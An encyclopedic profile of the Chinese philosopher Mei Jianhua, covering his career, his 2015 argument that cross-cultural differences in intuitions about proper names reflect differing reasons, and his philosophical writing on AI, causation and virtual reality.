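# Mei Jianhua: the career and work of a Chinese philosopher of mind

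## Who is Mei Jianhua, and where has he studied and worked?

Mei Jianhua (梅剑华, born 1980) is a Chinese philosopher of mind and experimental philosopher. He is a professor at Shanxi University in Taiyuan, northern China, and editor-in-chief of *Cognitive Science* (《认知科学》), a journal for work spanning philosophy and the sciences of the mind. Mei is his family name, though English-language notices sometimes put it last, as in "Jianhua Mei".

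People who follow Chinese discussion of artificial intelligence will probably first come across Mei as a speaker. In March 2025 he gave a seminar in Beijing on AI and philosophy, subtitled "From the Turing Test to Deepseek". Renmin University of China published a notice of it, *Rethinking the Relationship between Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* (2025). In 2026 he spoke about AI at a forum of Tsinghua University's Fangtang institute (方塘研究院), and afterwards had a long conversation with the *Beijing News* (新京报). That conversation, *对话哲学学者梅剑华* (2026), is the fullest recent profile of him.

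Philosophy of mind studies what minds, consciousness and thought are and how they relate to the physical world. The University of Sheffield's *Philosophy of Mind and Cognitive Science* lists questions such as what kinds of thing have a mind and what place subjective experience has in the natural world.

An intuition here means a judgement about a case that comes without explicit reasoning and that philosophers use as evidence for or against a theory. Suppose someone glances at a stopped clock that happens to show the right time. Many philosophers would immediately say that this person does not know what time it is. If they are right, a true belief with decent grounds can fall short of knowledge, and any theory that equates the two faces a counterexample. Moltmann (2025), in *Philosophical and Linguistic Intuitions and the Core-Periphery Distinction*, observes that many philosophers regard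 such judgements as essential to their work, using them as evidence and as premises, and that puzzles and paradoxes arise where the judgements seem to conflict.

Experimental philosophy uses surveys and experiments to study the judgements on which philosophical arguments rely. An experimental philosopher would put the clock story to a few hundred people, perhaps in several countries, and count the answers. Philosophers disagree about how useful the count is, because it measures what people are willing to call knowledge, and they could all be wrong. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews (*Experimental Philosophy, Rationalism, and Naturalism*) asks how studying people's intuitions about an issue could ever support conclusions about the issue itself.

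Mei's explanation in the 新京报 interview leans towards the critical use of experimental philosophy. He described traditional Western philosophy as fundamentally an elite philosophy, written by few women and few people of other skin colours. Much of philosophy, he said, depends on intuitions that may differ with gender, culture or occupation. If they do, a theory based on the intuitions of one narrow group has less support than its defenders supposed. Variation alone would not show which group is right, or that none is. As an example from ethics, he said that someone whose intuition is that killing is wrong, whoever the victim, will build one sort of ethical theory on it. He also mentioned that emotional areas of the brain are active when people make rational judgements, but he named no study, and the claim as stated is too vague to support much. He declined to call himself an experimentalist,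 saying that such labels have bad effects and that experimental philosophy is more like a method.

### Education

According to 新京报, Mei is from Zigui County in Hubei province, and his ancestral home is Longshan, in western Hunan. He recalled growing up in a mountain village that had no electricity until he was eight, and starting junior secondary school in 1992.

Mei's next documented step was a doctorate from Peking University. *Jianhua Mei*, a profile by the Berggruen Institute, a think tank where he later held a fellowship, gives the subject as analytic and comparative philosophy. Analytic philosophy, the dominant tradition in English-speaking universities, relies on close argument and attention to language and logic. Comparative philosophy sets the ideas of different traditions side by side, in Mei's case Chinese and Western ones.

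Mei now draws on both halves of that training when he explains his field. He told 新京报 that Greek philosophers pursued truth through reasoning and rebuttal, and their successors felt free to overturn them, while ancient Chinese thinkers cared more about how to become a good person and presented new ideas as commentary on old texts. He suggested that this difference is partly about cognition, because the propositions people arrive at have something to do with how they think. For that reason, he places experimental philosophy close to cultural and social psychology.

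Neither profile gives the year of the doctorate, the supervisor, the thesis title or any earlier degree. The school date allows a rough estimate. A pupil who entered junior secondary school in 1992 would normally start university in about 1998 and finish a first degree, a master's and a doctorate in about 2007 at the earliest. By 2015 Mei was publishing from a university post that would ordinarily require a doctorate in China. Mei therefore probably received the doctorate between about 2007 and 2015, though the only firm upper limit is the date of the Berggruen profile, about 2022.

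### Capital Normal University

That post was at Capital Normal University in Beijing. Mei listed the university as his affiliation in a 2015 paper on intuitions and the reasons behind them, and he was still there in 2018, when he chaired a seminar on campus on the afternoon of 24 May. The speaker's employer, Renmin University of China (中国人民大学), announced the seminar in *讲座预告|昆玉河畔学术论坛* (2018), which gives Mei's university but not his rank. It is unclear when he joined Capital Normal and whether he was already a full professor there.

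The seminar gives some idea of Mei's academic circle. The speaker on "Mind, Religion and Experimental Philosophy" was Daniel Lim, an associate professor at Renmin with a first degree in computer science from Berkeley and a Cambridge doctorate in the history and philosophy of science. Lim set out to connect three debates. One, in the philosophy of mind, is about non-reductive physicalism, the view that everything mental depends on the physical but mental states are not identical to physical states. Critics object that if the firing of nerve cells is already enough to make an arm go up, the decision to raise the arm seems to play no part in causing the movement.

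Lim saw interesting similarities between this debate and a second one, over whether science and religion are compatible. Lim doesn't describe them in the abstract, but the obvious parallel is that a complete natural explanation of an event seems to leave as little role for God as for the decision. The third debate was among experimental philosophers, who had been studying consciousness and free will, and Lim thought their work was relevant to the other two debates.

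Ten invited guests joined them, six from Capital Normal and one each from Renmin, Tsinghua, Peking and Beijing Normal universities. Chairing such a session is a routine duty and doesn't commit the chair to the speaker's views. Still, the event was in Mei's two fields, and he took part alongside analytic philosophers from five Beijing universities. That was the last year for which there is evidence of him at Capital Normal.

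### Shanxi University

Mei was a professor at Shanxi University's School of Philosophy and Sociology by the time of his 2022–2023 Berggruen Institute fellowship on the metaphysics of virtual reality. The profile describes the fellowship's work as still to come, so it probably dates from 2022. He therefore moved to Shanxi between late May 2018 and about 2022.

Mei told 新京报 that "six or seven years ago" he had made some changes in his life, moved to the edge of academia and begun to form connections with different kinds of people. Counting back from 2026 gives 2019 or 2020, which is inside the interval. The remark fits a move to Shanxi in those years, but it is not good evidence for one. Mei did not mention a change of university, and a professorship in a large philosophy school is an odd thing to call the edge of academia. He was talking about midlife and about finding room for a life outside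 one's profession.

According to Shanxi University's guide for applicants (2022), the school grew out of a philosophy department that opened in 1980, and has 75 full-time teachers and researchers, 38 of them full professors. Its leading subject is philosophy of science and technology, with a research centre that the Ministry of Education recognises as a key base for the humanities and social sciences. In 2022 the university's philosophy programme entered the "Double First-Class" scheme, through which the Chinese state backs selected universities and disciplines. So Mei left the capital for a provincial university, but one with considerable standing in his subject.

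The school also seems to suit his interests. The Berggruen Institute says his main concern is how to understand consciousness, causality, the self and reality in light of contemporary science. It also lists metaphysics and pre-Qin philosophy (Chinese thought from before the first imperial dynasty began in 221 BCE) among his fields. In 2022 the school had four teaching sections: philosophy of science and technology, Marxist philosophy and ethics, foreign philosophy and logic, and Chinese philosophy and religion. Mei's work could fit in at least three of them, but the guide does not list him under any.

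For the March 2025 seminar, Renmin University of China introduced Mei as a doctoral supervisor at Shanxi's School of Philosophy. 新京报 gave the same affiliation in a 2026 interview and called him a professor. The interview was online by 7 August, the date on the web portal NetEase's (网易) copy, *对话哲学学者梅剑华* (2026). Both introductions leave "and Sociology" out of the school's name. This may reflect a reorganisation at Shanxi or only a shorter form of the name, and it does not suggest that Mei changed jobs.

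The fields listed for him vary a little more between introductions. The Berggruen Institute and Renmin University of China both include the philosophy of artificial intelligence. 新京报 lists philosophy of mind, experimental philosophy and the comparison of Chinese and Western philosophy, but not AI, although a talk on AI had prompted the interview.

### The journal

Mei's editorial work goes under several names, which makes it look like more than one job. The Berggruen Institute credits him with a publication called *Human Cognition*, which he "sponsors". 新京报 calls him editor-in-chief of the bilingual journal 《认知科学》, which means "Cognitive Science". These are almost certainly one publication. A Chinese directory of periodicals has an entry, 万维书刊网's *认知科学(英文)(Journal of Human Cognition)*, that joins the two titles and reproduces the journal's own description of itself, with Mei as chief editor.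 The entry dates from May 2024 and is the earliest clear evidence of him in that role. "Sponsors" is probably a loose translation for running the journal, since Chinese periodicals use the same English word for the institution that stands behind them. (The American journal *Cognitive Science* is a different publication.)

Mei's school at Shanxi and an interdisciplinary platform for philosophy and cognitive science at Renmin University back this journal. World Science Publishing House publishes it twice a year. The website 万维书刊网 warns authors that the journal has only an international serial number. Periodicals published in mainland China normally need a domestic number as well, and Chinese universities often give less credit for articles in journals without one.

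The word "bilingual" is harder to explain. The journal described itself in 2024 as an English-language one, and 万维书刊网's February 2026 entry, *《认知科学(英文)》(Journal of Human Cognition)期刊简介*, shows that it was inviting submissions in English. But its Chinese title includes the word "English" in brackets, which would be strange unless a Chinese edition existed or was planned. Mei's title may cover both editions.

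The earliest datable evidence of the journal is two articles whose DOIs, the permanent identifiers that publishers give to papers, contain the year 2019. The DOIs also seem to include issue numbers, 01 and 02, which would fit a half-yearly journal in its first year. But they don't establish when the journal was founded, and there is no evidence that Mei was its editor that early.

Both articles are surveys, and both read like translations from Chinese. *Cognitive science* (Zhou and Fu, 2019) reviews research programmes around the world and identifies several trends, including a renewed interest in emotion and a growing interest in how environment and culture shape the mind. The text must be much older than its identifier, because it describes the European Union's spending under a research programme that began in 2007 as still to come.

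The other survey, Cai's *Cognitive science research and the development of related discipline* (2019), has more bearing on Mei's career. Cai argues that Western philosophy moved from the study of objects to the knowing subject, then to language and finally to the mind, with each step preparing the next. He thought Chinese philosophy was still at the second stage, using the vocabulary of classical German philosophy, and had never gone through the analysis of language. Mei's training and the 2018 seminar are counterexamples, so this claim was too sweeping by the time the journal published it. But it shows that a senior philosopher at Tsinghua thought China had yet to build up philosophy of mind and saw cognitive science as the way to do so.

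The journal's current policy is more demanding than one would expect from those surveys. According to the 万维书刊网 entry of February 2026, the journal is open access and covers twenty fields, from neuroscience and artificial intelligence to musicology and classics. The editors ask contributors to write for readers outside their specialism and strongly encourage them to include a fairly long subsection on what their results mean for philosophy. Review is double-anonymous, and referees learn who wrote a paper only if the journal publishes it. Authors who have waited more than eight weeks can expect an update.

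## What has he argued about intuitions and language?

In 2015 Mei published a paper in Chinese, *从直觉到理由* ("From Intuitions to Reasons"), about one of the best-known experiments in his field. The experiment seemed to show that Chinese and American students have different intuitions about whom a name refers to. Mei argued instead that the two groups share their intuitions but differ in their reasons, meaning the considerations behind their answers, and that culture, class and occupation shape those reasons.

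### Two views of how names refer

Descriptivists hold that speakers associate a description with every name, and that the name refers to whoever fits the description best, or to nobody if nobody fits. On this view, if all you know about Gödel is that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, then your use of "Gödel" refers to whoever proved that.

The American philosopher Saul Kripke defended a different account, the causal-historical view. Someone introduces a name for a particular individual, and other people learn it and pass it on. A speaker who uses the name today refers to the individual at the start of that chain. The speaker may well have a description in mind, but it doesn't determine whom the name refers to, and it may be entirely false.

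Descriptivism and the causal-historical view differ on Kripke's Gödel case. Suppose that a man called Schmidt proved the theorem, but his friend Gödel got hold of the manuscript and was credited with the work. Most people have heard only one thing about Gödel, that he proved the theorem. When one of them says "Gödel", the description in the speaker's mind fits Schmidt, so descriptivism implies that the speaker is talking about Schmidt. But the name reached the speaker through a chain of users that leads back to Gödel, so the causal-historical view implies that the speaker is talking about Gödel.

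Kripke thought it obvious that the speaker is not talking about Schmidt. Almost all philosophers agreed, including most of his opponents, and later descriptivists revised their theories to allow for such cases.

### The 2004 experiment

Machery, Mallon and colleagues (2004), in *Semantics, cross-cultural style*, asked whether people outside Western philosophy departments would also agree. They read the psychological literature as showing that East Asians are more inclined to classify things by similarity, and Westerners to focus on causes. On descriptivist theories, a name refers to whatever matches a description associated with it, while on Kripke's account it refers to whatever stands at the start of a causal chain. The researchers therefore predicted that Americans would side with Kripke more often than Chinese participants would.

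They tested undergraduates at Rutgers University and the University of Hong Kong. After exclusions, they had 31 Western and 41 Chinese participants. Everyone read four short stories in English. Two were based on Kripke's Gödel case. One used Kripke's own characters, and the other used the Chinese astronomer Tsu Ch'ung Chih, who in the story stole his discovery about the solstices. The other two were based on Kripke's Jonah case, in which the description associated with a name fits nobody because legend has distorted every fact about the name's original bearer.

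After each Gödel story, the students chose whether the speaker was talking about the real discoverer or the person who took the credit. The Kripkean answer scored 1 and the other 0, so the total for each pair of stories was between 0 and 2.

| Mean score (0 to 2) | Western students | Chinese students |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel cases | 1.13 | 0.63 |
| Jonah cases | 1.23 | 1.32 |

The difference on the Gödel cases was statistically significant, and an earlier pilot with different stories had given a similar result. The Jonah cases showed no significant difference. Machery and colleagues suggested that those stories might have been too long and complicated, or that both groups were reluctant to interpret a speaker as talking about no one.

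Each group was also divided. On average, the American students gave Kripke's answer about 57% of the time and the Hong Kong students about 32%, so more than two-fifths of the American answers went against an intuition that philosophers had treated as obvious.

Machery and colleagues concluded that philosophers may not assume that everyone shares their intuitions about reference, and that if intuitions vary, someone has to explain whose should count. They thought it very implausible that Western academic philosophers had the most reliable intuitions, since years of training and selection might only have reinforced the judgements that the profession already favoured. Their argument does not show that Kripke was wrong about names. In a companion paper, *Against Arguments from Reference*, Mallon, Machery and colleagues also concluded that philosophers should stop using theories of reference to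 support conclusions on other subjects.

### Mei's reply

Mei questioned the inference from different answers to different intuitions, so he did not need to dispute the numbers. It is unclear whether he ran his own survey to support the alternative, which his paper's subtitle presents as a "possible new development" for experimental philosophy.

He needs cases in which people share an intuition but give different answers. Suppose two students read the Gödel story, and both immediately have the intuition that "Gödel" names the man everyone calls Gödel. One gives that answer. The other reflects that Schmidt, the real discoverer, deserves the credit, and chooses him instead.

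This possibility is a real problem for the 2004 argument. *Intuitions and the theory of reference*, a paper on the same debate, makes a similar point that surveys collect people's responses to thought experiments, which may or may not reflect their intuitions. But if survey answers don't reveal students' intuitions, they also can't show that two groups of students have the same intuition, so Mei needs separate evidence for that.

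One possible source is the theory, held by many linguists, that speakers' intuitions about their language derive from their underlying competence in it. Devitt (2012), who thinks the theory is false, points out in *Whither Experimental Semantics?* that it would predict no cultural variation if East Asians and Westerners have the same competence with names. Anyone who accepted it would have to explain the differing answers in some other way, and differing reasons would be an obvious candidate. This is probably the best foundation for Mei's claim, whether or not he had it in mind.

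Mei's distinction is also harder to draw when students answer spontaneously. Intuitions come without explicit reasoning, so a student who works out an answer is not reporting one, and in that case the distinction is clear. But many of the students presumably answered spontaneously, and their reason could be a consideration that influenced them without their noticing, such as a habit of attending to causes. Machery and colleagues proposed this kind of influence to explain why the intuitions differ. If reasons of this kind vary between cultures, intuitions will vary with them, and Mei's conclusion does not follow.

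The distinction seems to hold for considered answers but not for immediate ones. We can't tell from the 2004 data which kind the students gave, because they only chose between two options. We also can't learn anything about occupation from the data, since all the participants were undergraduates. A better test would have people answer at once and then again after some thought. If Mei is right, the gap between the groups should be small at first and grow with reflection.

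Another approach is to ask people for their reasons. The website ux-phi, on its page *Experiments*, offers "Socratic questionnaires", a method that Hansen, Francis and Greening described in 2024. The participant makes a judgement about a case, and an interlocutor then asks for an explanation and challenges it. Mei calls for something similar in the title of his paper, though there is no sign that the two are connected. However, people may invent their explanations after making the judgement.

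A weaker version of Mei's view looks more plausible. In *Where Intuitions Conflict*, Weinberg (2026) reports a hypothesis by the Yale philosopher Joshua Knobe that people often disagree about a thought experiment because each of them feels pulled in both directions. Machery and colleagues had already suggested that the same person might have Kripkean intuitions on some occasions and descriptivist ones on others. Perhaps, then, American and Chinese students share both intuitions about Gödel, and their backgrounds affect which one prevails. That would explain why each group was so divided. But it would not rescue Kripke's method, because conflicting intuitions do not favour either theory.

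Mei's own version would only partly rescue it. Philosophers can evaluate reasons in a way they cannot evaluate bare intuitions. A student who chooses Schmidt because Schmidt deserves the credit has answered the wrong question, and it seems fair to discount that answer. But if culture, class and occupation shape people's reasons, they shape philosophers' reasons too, so the question of whose reasons should count returns.

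### Other objections to the experiment

In 2011 the philosophers Justin Sytsma and Jonathan Livengood raised an objection close to Mei's. The students had to decide whom John, the speaker in the story, is talking about when he uses the name "Gödel", but the question didn't specify whether to answer from John's point of view or the narrator's. John believes that Gödel proved the theorem, while the narrator knows about the theft. A student who adopts John's perspective may choose "the person who really discovered the incompleteness of arithmetic" without holding a descriptivist view of names. When Sytsma and Livengood made the perspective explicit, Americans' answers shifted.

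Like Mei, they placed the problem in how participants' intuitions were turned into survey answers. Their proposal is easier to assess than his because it identifies one specific misreading, which they tested. Machery and colleagues had conceded in 2004 that the two groups might have interpreted the question differently. But when Sytsma, Livengood and two colleagues later compared Japanese and American participants, they again found a difference. Ambiguity probably explains some of the answers, but not the whole difference between the groups.

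Devitt, a defender of the causal view, accepts the 2004 results as puzzling evidence but tries to reduce their significance with three arguments. First, he argues that intuitions about the Gödel case contribute little to Kripke's refutation of descriptivism, which other intuitions support. Second, he argues that philosophers' intuitions about such cases deserve more trust than those of untrained people. Third, he argues that researchers should mainly test how people use names, and ask less about their opinions on reference. They could search collections of real text, or get people to talk and record which names they use for whom. The Gödel story is a small example of usage, since the thief is called "Gödel" throughout and readers seem to follow it without difficulty.

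The third step is the most persuasive, and it also bears on Mei's work. If usage is the better evidence, moving from intuitions to reasons takes researchers further from usage, because a reason is one more thing people say about their answers.

Devitt also doubts that the psychology supported the prediction. He found that a paper cited for the claim about Westerners and causation hardly mentions causality and discusses rule-based thinking instead. The philosopher Genoveva Martí, whom he cites, thought the opposite prediction was at least as natural, because psychologists describe East Asian thinking as socially oriented and, on Kripke's view, reference depends on a community of speakers. If these critics are right, the experimenters predicted the result correctly but nobody has a good explanation of it. That leaves room for Mei's explanation but does not support it.

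The experimenters had an answer to the second step before Devitt took it. They suspected that training reinforces intuitions without improving them. In *If Folk Intuitions Vary, Then What?*, Machery, Mallon and colleagues argued that most of the criticisms fail to address their concerns. They said they meant to challenge how philosophers choose between theories of reference, not to refute Kripke's argument against descriptivism. Devitt called this disingenuous, because Kripke's argument was their main example of the method. He has a point, but even if Kripke's argument depends little on the Gödel case, variation in a judgement that philosophers took to be universal is a reason to check other such judgements.

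The finding rests on small samples of 31 and 41. Sytsma, Reuter and Willemsen (2026), in *Experimental Philosophy*, acknowledge that some early studies in the field fell short of current standards on sample size and statistical reporting. But other researchers have also found the difference. Li, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *What is in a Name?*, describe the East–West differences in past work as systematic. They studied when in development the differences emerge and found them already present at age seven. This is a problem for part of Mei's explanation, because seven-year-olds have no occupations. Occupation therefore cannot first produce the difference, though culture still could, and a child's family background might matter too.

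### His account in 2026

Mei was still interested in these questions in the 2026 新京报 interview. His remark there about elite philosophy resembles Machery and colleagues' complaint about relying on a narrow cross-section of humanity. It is also hard to reconcile with Devitt's preference for expert intuitions, since the experts are the elite Mei had in mind.

But when he explained experimental philosophy in the interview, he said that *intuitions* may differ between groups, whereas in 2015 he had attributed the differences to people's reasons. He may have changed his mind, though more likely he was summarising what experimental philosophers generally think for a popular audience and left out his own refinement. Either way, the interview is not good evidence that he still holds the 2015 view.

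He also said that scientists test their claims by experiment and need not consider what the knowing subject thinks, whereas an ethical theory can grow out of someone's intuition. He did not say whether language is more like ethics or science. Names seem to fall in between, because the facts about whom a name refers to depend on what its users do, even if none of them can describe those facts correctly. This would explain why surveys look more relevant to reference than to physics, and why people find it so hard to agree on what the surveys should measure.

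Mei called experimental philosophy "highly reflective", and his subsequent remarks about travel suggest why he values it. He said that thinkers in ancient China went from state to state to debate, and that people who had assumed they were right began to think when they met others who were completely different. A cross-cultural survey can have the same effect on a philosopher who expected everyone to agree about Gödel, but it does not settle who is right, and Mei did not suggest that it would.

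His description leaves out a good deal of current work. Sytsma and colleagues note that practitioners increasingly define the field broadly, as the testing of any empirical claim that arises in philosophy, whether or not it involves intuitions. One of their examples is a study by Eric Schwitzgebel, who wanted to know whether studying ethics makes people behave better. He checked the holdings of 32 academic libraries and found that ethics books were more likely to be missing than comparable philosophy books. Mei might well like this kind of research into behavior, since he said elsewhere in the interview that expressing an idea and living by it are often two different things.

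## How did he come to write on artificial intelligence, and what does he say?

Mei's earliest known paper on artificial intelligence, 《人工智能与因果推断——兼论奇点问题》 ("Artificial Intelligence and Causal Inference, with a Discussion of the Singularity"), appeared in 2019, more than three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. It came out in the sixth issue of 哲学研究, a Chinese philosophy journal. The singularity usually means a point at which machines improve themselves so fast that people can no longer predict or control what follows.

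Mei did not explain why he turned to AI in his 2026 interview with 新京报, so any account of how he moved there from the philosophy of mind is an inference from his other interests.

It is easy to infer how Mei came to AI, since two of the main concerns in his Berggruen Institute profile, consciousness and causality, lead to it fairly directly. Physicalists hold that everything is physical, including minds. If they are right, a mind needs only matter arranged in a suitable way, and it is natural to ask whether a computer could be arranged that way. Physicalism doesn't settle the answer, since a physicalist can think that only living brains can produce minds. The profile gives Mei's questions but not his answers, and it is unclear whether he is a physicalist.

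The same debate involves causation. The seminar Mei chaired in 2018 dealt partly with the objection that nerve cells cause an arm to move, so the decision to move it plays no part. One reply is that the decision causes the movement if changing the decision would change the movement. Critics answer that nobody can change the decision while leaving the nerve cells as they were. To assess this exchange, a philosopher needs a theory of what it means to change one thing and see what happens to another. The best-known mathematical theory of this kind comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who also used it to criticise AI.

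### Pearl's three levels

Mei's 2019 paper almost certainly deals with Pearl's criticism of AI. Wu and Yu (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Ladder of Causation*, cite it as one of two Chinese discussions of that criticism. Pearl made the criticism in about 2018, and a Chinese translation of his popular book on causation appeared in 2019, so Mei took the subject up early.

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018). One of his examples, aspirin, illustrates all three.

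| Level | Question | Pearl's notation |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do people who take aspirin get rid of their headaches more often? | P(y∣x) |
| Intervention | If I take aspirin, will my headache go? | P(y∣do(x)) |
| Counterfactual | I took aspirin and my headache went. Would it have gone anyway? | P(yₓ∣x′, y′) |

The first expression is an ordinary conditional probability, the chance of y among cases where x is observed. In the second, "do" means that someone sets x, whatever its value would otherwise have been. The third is the chance that y would have happened under x, given that x′ and y′ actually happened.

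An invented example shows why the levels differ. Suppose 200 people have headaches, half of them mild and half severe, and those with severe headaches are more likely to take aspirin. The table gives the number who recover within two hours.

| | Took aspirin | Took nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| Severe | 40 of 80 (50%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Everyone | 58 of 100 (58%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |

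At the level of association, aspirin looks harmful, because 58% of those who took it recovered, compared with 70% of those who didn't. This association is a good basis for prediction. If all you know is that someone took an aspirin, it is reasonable to expect a slower recovery, since the headache was probably a bad one.

But it is the wrong basis for deciding whether to take one. For that we need to know what would happen if everyone took aspirin, and then if nobody did. Pearl's formula for a case like this is to work out the recovery rate separately for each severity and then average the results according to how common each severity is:

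P(y∣do(x)) = Σ P(y∣x, z) P(z), summed over the values of z

Here z is the severity. With aspirin the result is half of 90% plus half of 50%, or 70%. Without it the result is half of 80% plus half of 30%, or 55%. So aspirin raises the recovery rate by 15 percentage points, although the raw totals showed a lower recovery rate with aspirin.

The formula works only if severity is the one thing that influences both who takes aspirin and who recovers. Pearl notes that with just these three variables, no amount of data could confirm or refute that assumption, so it has to come from someone's understanding of headaches.

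The counterfactual question is harder again. If a person with a severe headache took an aspirin and recovered, would they have recovered without it? Suppose a perfect experiment showed that 50% of such people recover with aspirin and 30% without it. If aspirin never prevents recovery, then of every 50 people who recovered with it, 30 would have recovered anyway, and it made the difference for the other 20, or 40%. But if aspirin helps some people and hinders others, the 30% who recover without it and the 50% who recover with it could be entirely different people, and the drug could have made the difference for everyone who took it and recovered. The experiment is compatible with any figure from 40% to 100%, because nobody can both take and not take an aspirin for the same headache.

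Pearl's general claim is that a question at one level can be answered only with information from that level or a higher one. He argued that this limits machine learning, because a system that only adjusts its parameters to fit data, and uses nothing outside the data, stays at the level of association however sophisticated the fitting. He wrote in 2018 that no learning machine in operation could predict what would happen "if we ban cigarettes", because that had never been tried. His remedy was to give machines a causal model. Such a system would take a question, some assumptions about what affects what, and the data. It would first work out whether the question has an answer under those assumptions, and report failure if it does not.

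It is unclear what Mei concluded from this. His subtitle suggests that he used it to assess the singularity, but he could have argued in either direction. A machine that can't reason about the effects of changes it has never seen would struggle to redesign itself, so a sceptic about the singularity could borrow Pearl's criticism. But Pearl also believed that causal reasoning had become a matter of mathematics and that machines could be given it, so someone who expects very capable AI could cite him too. When Wu and Yu mention the support that Pearl's criticism attracted, they cite a book by the American researchers Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, not Mei's paper.

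### What language models did to Pearl's criticism

Wu and Yu, who work at Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, argue that large language models refuted Pearl's criticism of AI but that his theory of causation is still useful. They admit that they had found the criticism insightful.

Wu and Yu begin with how ChatGPT works. The system splits text into small units called tokens and represents each one as a list of numbers, so that words with similar uses get similar lists. It then adjusts those numbers based on the surrounding text and predicts what comes next. OpenAI trained it on an enormous amount of text and then refined it using people's ratings of its answers. According to Wu and Yu, the system learns correlations between pieces of text at every stage, and nobody gave it the causal model that Pearl thought necessary.

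By Pearl's reasoning, such a system should have been stuck at the first level, but GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, went beyond it. Wu and Yu rely on tests by Emre Kıcıman and colleagues, in which language models scored 97% at judging which of two things causes the other, 92% at counterfactual reasoning, and 86% at identifying necessary and sufficient causes in short scenarios. Wu and Yu add that Pearl admitted in a September 2023 interview that he had been wrong about this.

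Their explanation is that Pearl had the wrong kind of data in mind. He was arguing against statisticians who hoped to get everything out of tables of measurements. Language models learn from text, and people who write about headaches say what aspirin does, as well as who took it and who recovered. A model trained on enough of this writing can pick up causal knowledge that the writers already had.

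This seems right, but it makes "refuted" a little too strong. Pearl's rule is that answering a question requires information from the question's level or above. A report of a clinical trial contains information about interventions, and a doctor's account of why a patient recovered contains a counterfactual judgement. So a language model has had access to information from all three levels, and its success is compatible with the rule. Pearl's prediction about which machines would be confined to the bottom level failed because he assumed that a system trained by fitting data would only ever receive associations.

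Pearl himself allowed for another way out of the bottom level. He wrote that children learn about interventions by playing with things, and that AI planning systems learn about them by acting. A language model that can run programs or carry out experiments gets this kind of information for itself. Wu and Yu submitted their paper in June 2024 and were thinking mainly of a chatbot that answers questions, so they don't discuss this. The models they describe are now well out of date.

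The second half of their argument is about why anyone still needs Pearl's mathematics. To use it, a researcher must first draw a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect, and everything afterwards depends on the graph being correct. Wu and Yu think this has been the main obstacle to using the theory in the social sciences. Algorithms that try to find the graph from data often end up with several that fit equally well. Some important variables can't be measured, so the researcher has to know that they matter and add them to the graph. In practice, people mostly rely on their own expertise, and philosophers have mostly stuck to toy examples.

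Language models can help here because they can draw on far more background knowledge than any one researcher has. Wu and Yu suggest using them to propose graphs and to find gaps in graphs that people have drawn. In the aspirin case, a model could identify severity as the missing factor. A person or program would still have to put the numbers through the formula to find that aspirin helps by 15 points. This division of labour is sensible, but it doesn't require a human for either task, since a language model that can write code can do the calculation too.

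Wu and Yu are less convincing on whether language models really understand causes. They compare the models to the man in John Searle's Chinese room, who answers questions in Chinese by following written rules, without knowing a word of the language, and they say that machines do not yet have "genuine" causal ability. Shortly afterwards they call the matter uncertain and allow that causal inference might be nothing more than very abstract pattern recognition. If that is possible, they can't be sure that a system which recognises the patterns lacks causal ability.

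Wu and Yu's first point is the strongest objection to the paper if Mei relied in 2019 on Pearl's judgment of the machine learning of the time, but it weakens the paper much less if Mei mainly wanted to explain what causal reasoning involves.

### From virtual reality to the Fangtang Forum

Mei's next documented project in this area was for his 2022–2023 Berggruen fellowship. According to the Berggruen Institute, he planned to draw on Eastern and Western traditions, and on the technology itself, to work out what reality is and give virtual reality a foundation in metaphysics, the part of philosophy concerned with what exists and what it is like. The basic question is what sort of thing you encounter when you put on a headset. A virtual chair could be a real object made of data, as the philosopher David Chalmers argues, or a kind of fiction, no more real than a chair in a novel.

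On the Chinese side, an obvious starting point would be the *Zhuangzi*, a pre-Qin classic. In its best-known story, a man dreams he is a butterfly and, on waking, cannot tell whether he is now a butterfly dreaming of being a man. The institute does not mention which texts Mei planned to use or what he concluded.

Virtual reality and AI are different technologies, linked by the idea of simulation, which Mei himself brought up in 2026. He had already moved on to language models by March 2025, as his Beijing seminar "From the Turing Test to Deepseek" shows. DeepSeek is a Chinese company whose models had attracted worldwide attention that January.

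The Fangtang Forum (方塘论坛), run by Tsinghua University's Fangtang institute, opened in Beijing on 22 June 2026. Liu (2026), one of the speakers, gives its English title in *AI Virtue* as "AI Next: Key Questions and Philosophical Responses". 巩 (2026) reported in *2026方塘论坛在京举行 探讨AI时代的关键哲学问题* that the central event was a conversation between Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award, and the anthropologist Xiang Biao. The computer scientist Huang Tiejun, the Kyoto philosopher Deguchi Yasuo and Liu, a scholar of digital humanities, gave keynotes. Liu's was about which words of praise, such as "true", "accurate" and "creative", people apply to AI, and whether those standards still suit it.

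The four smaller panels covered what AI means for the theory of knowledge; computational philosophy and AI ethics; the worth of human beings when there is less work for them to do; and the future of the humanities. According to the introduction to the 新京报 interview, Mei was a guest at the forum and talked about AI from a philosophical point of view. Neither that introduction nor 巩's report includes the content of his talk. He may have spoken on one of the first two panels, which seem closest to his interests, but this is only a guess.

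### What he said in August 2026

Mei mentioned AI several times in the interview. He made his most general claim about it after the interviewer observed that children now grow up in digital surroundings, with less and less bodily experience of the world, and asked what he thought of this.

Mei answered that, in theory, AI can simulate anything we can imagine. He thought that in practice this would help people who already have plenty of real-life experience, and might limit people who don't.

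The theoretical claim can't be true as stated. We can imagine a program that inspects any other program and always correctly predicts whether it will stop, but Alan Turing's work in the 1930s implies that no computer can do this. Mei was presumably thinking of scenes and experiences, for which the claim is much more plausible. The claim also leaves open whether a simulation has the properties of the thing it simulates. A simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet, but philosophers disagree about whether a simulated mind would be a real mind.

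The practical claim is more interesting, and Mei gave an example that complicates it. He said that a virtual world might help an autistic child build some initial confidence, whereas other children need protecting from having their lives narrowed by one. But an autistic child who lacks confidence with other people may well have had less experience of them than most children. If virtual practice helps that child, having little real experience isn't always a reason to stay away from virtual worlds. Perhaps what matters is whether the virtual world leads back to the real one. Mei cited no research on this, though it could be tested.

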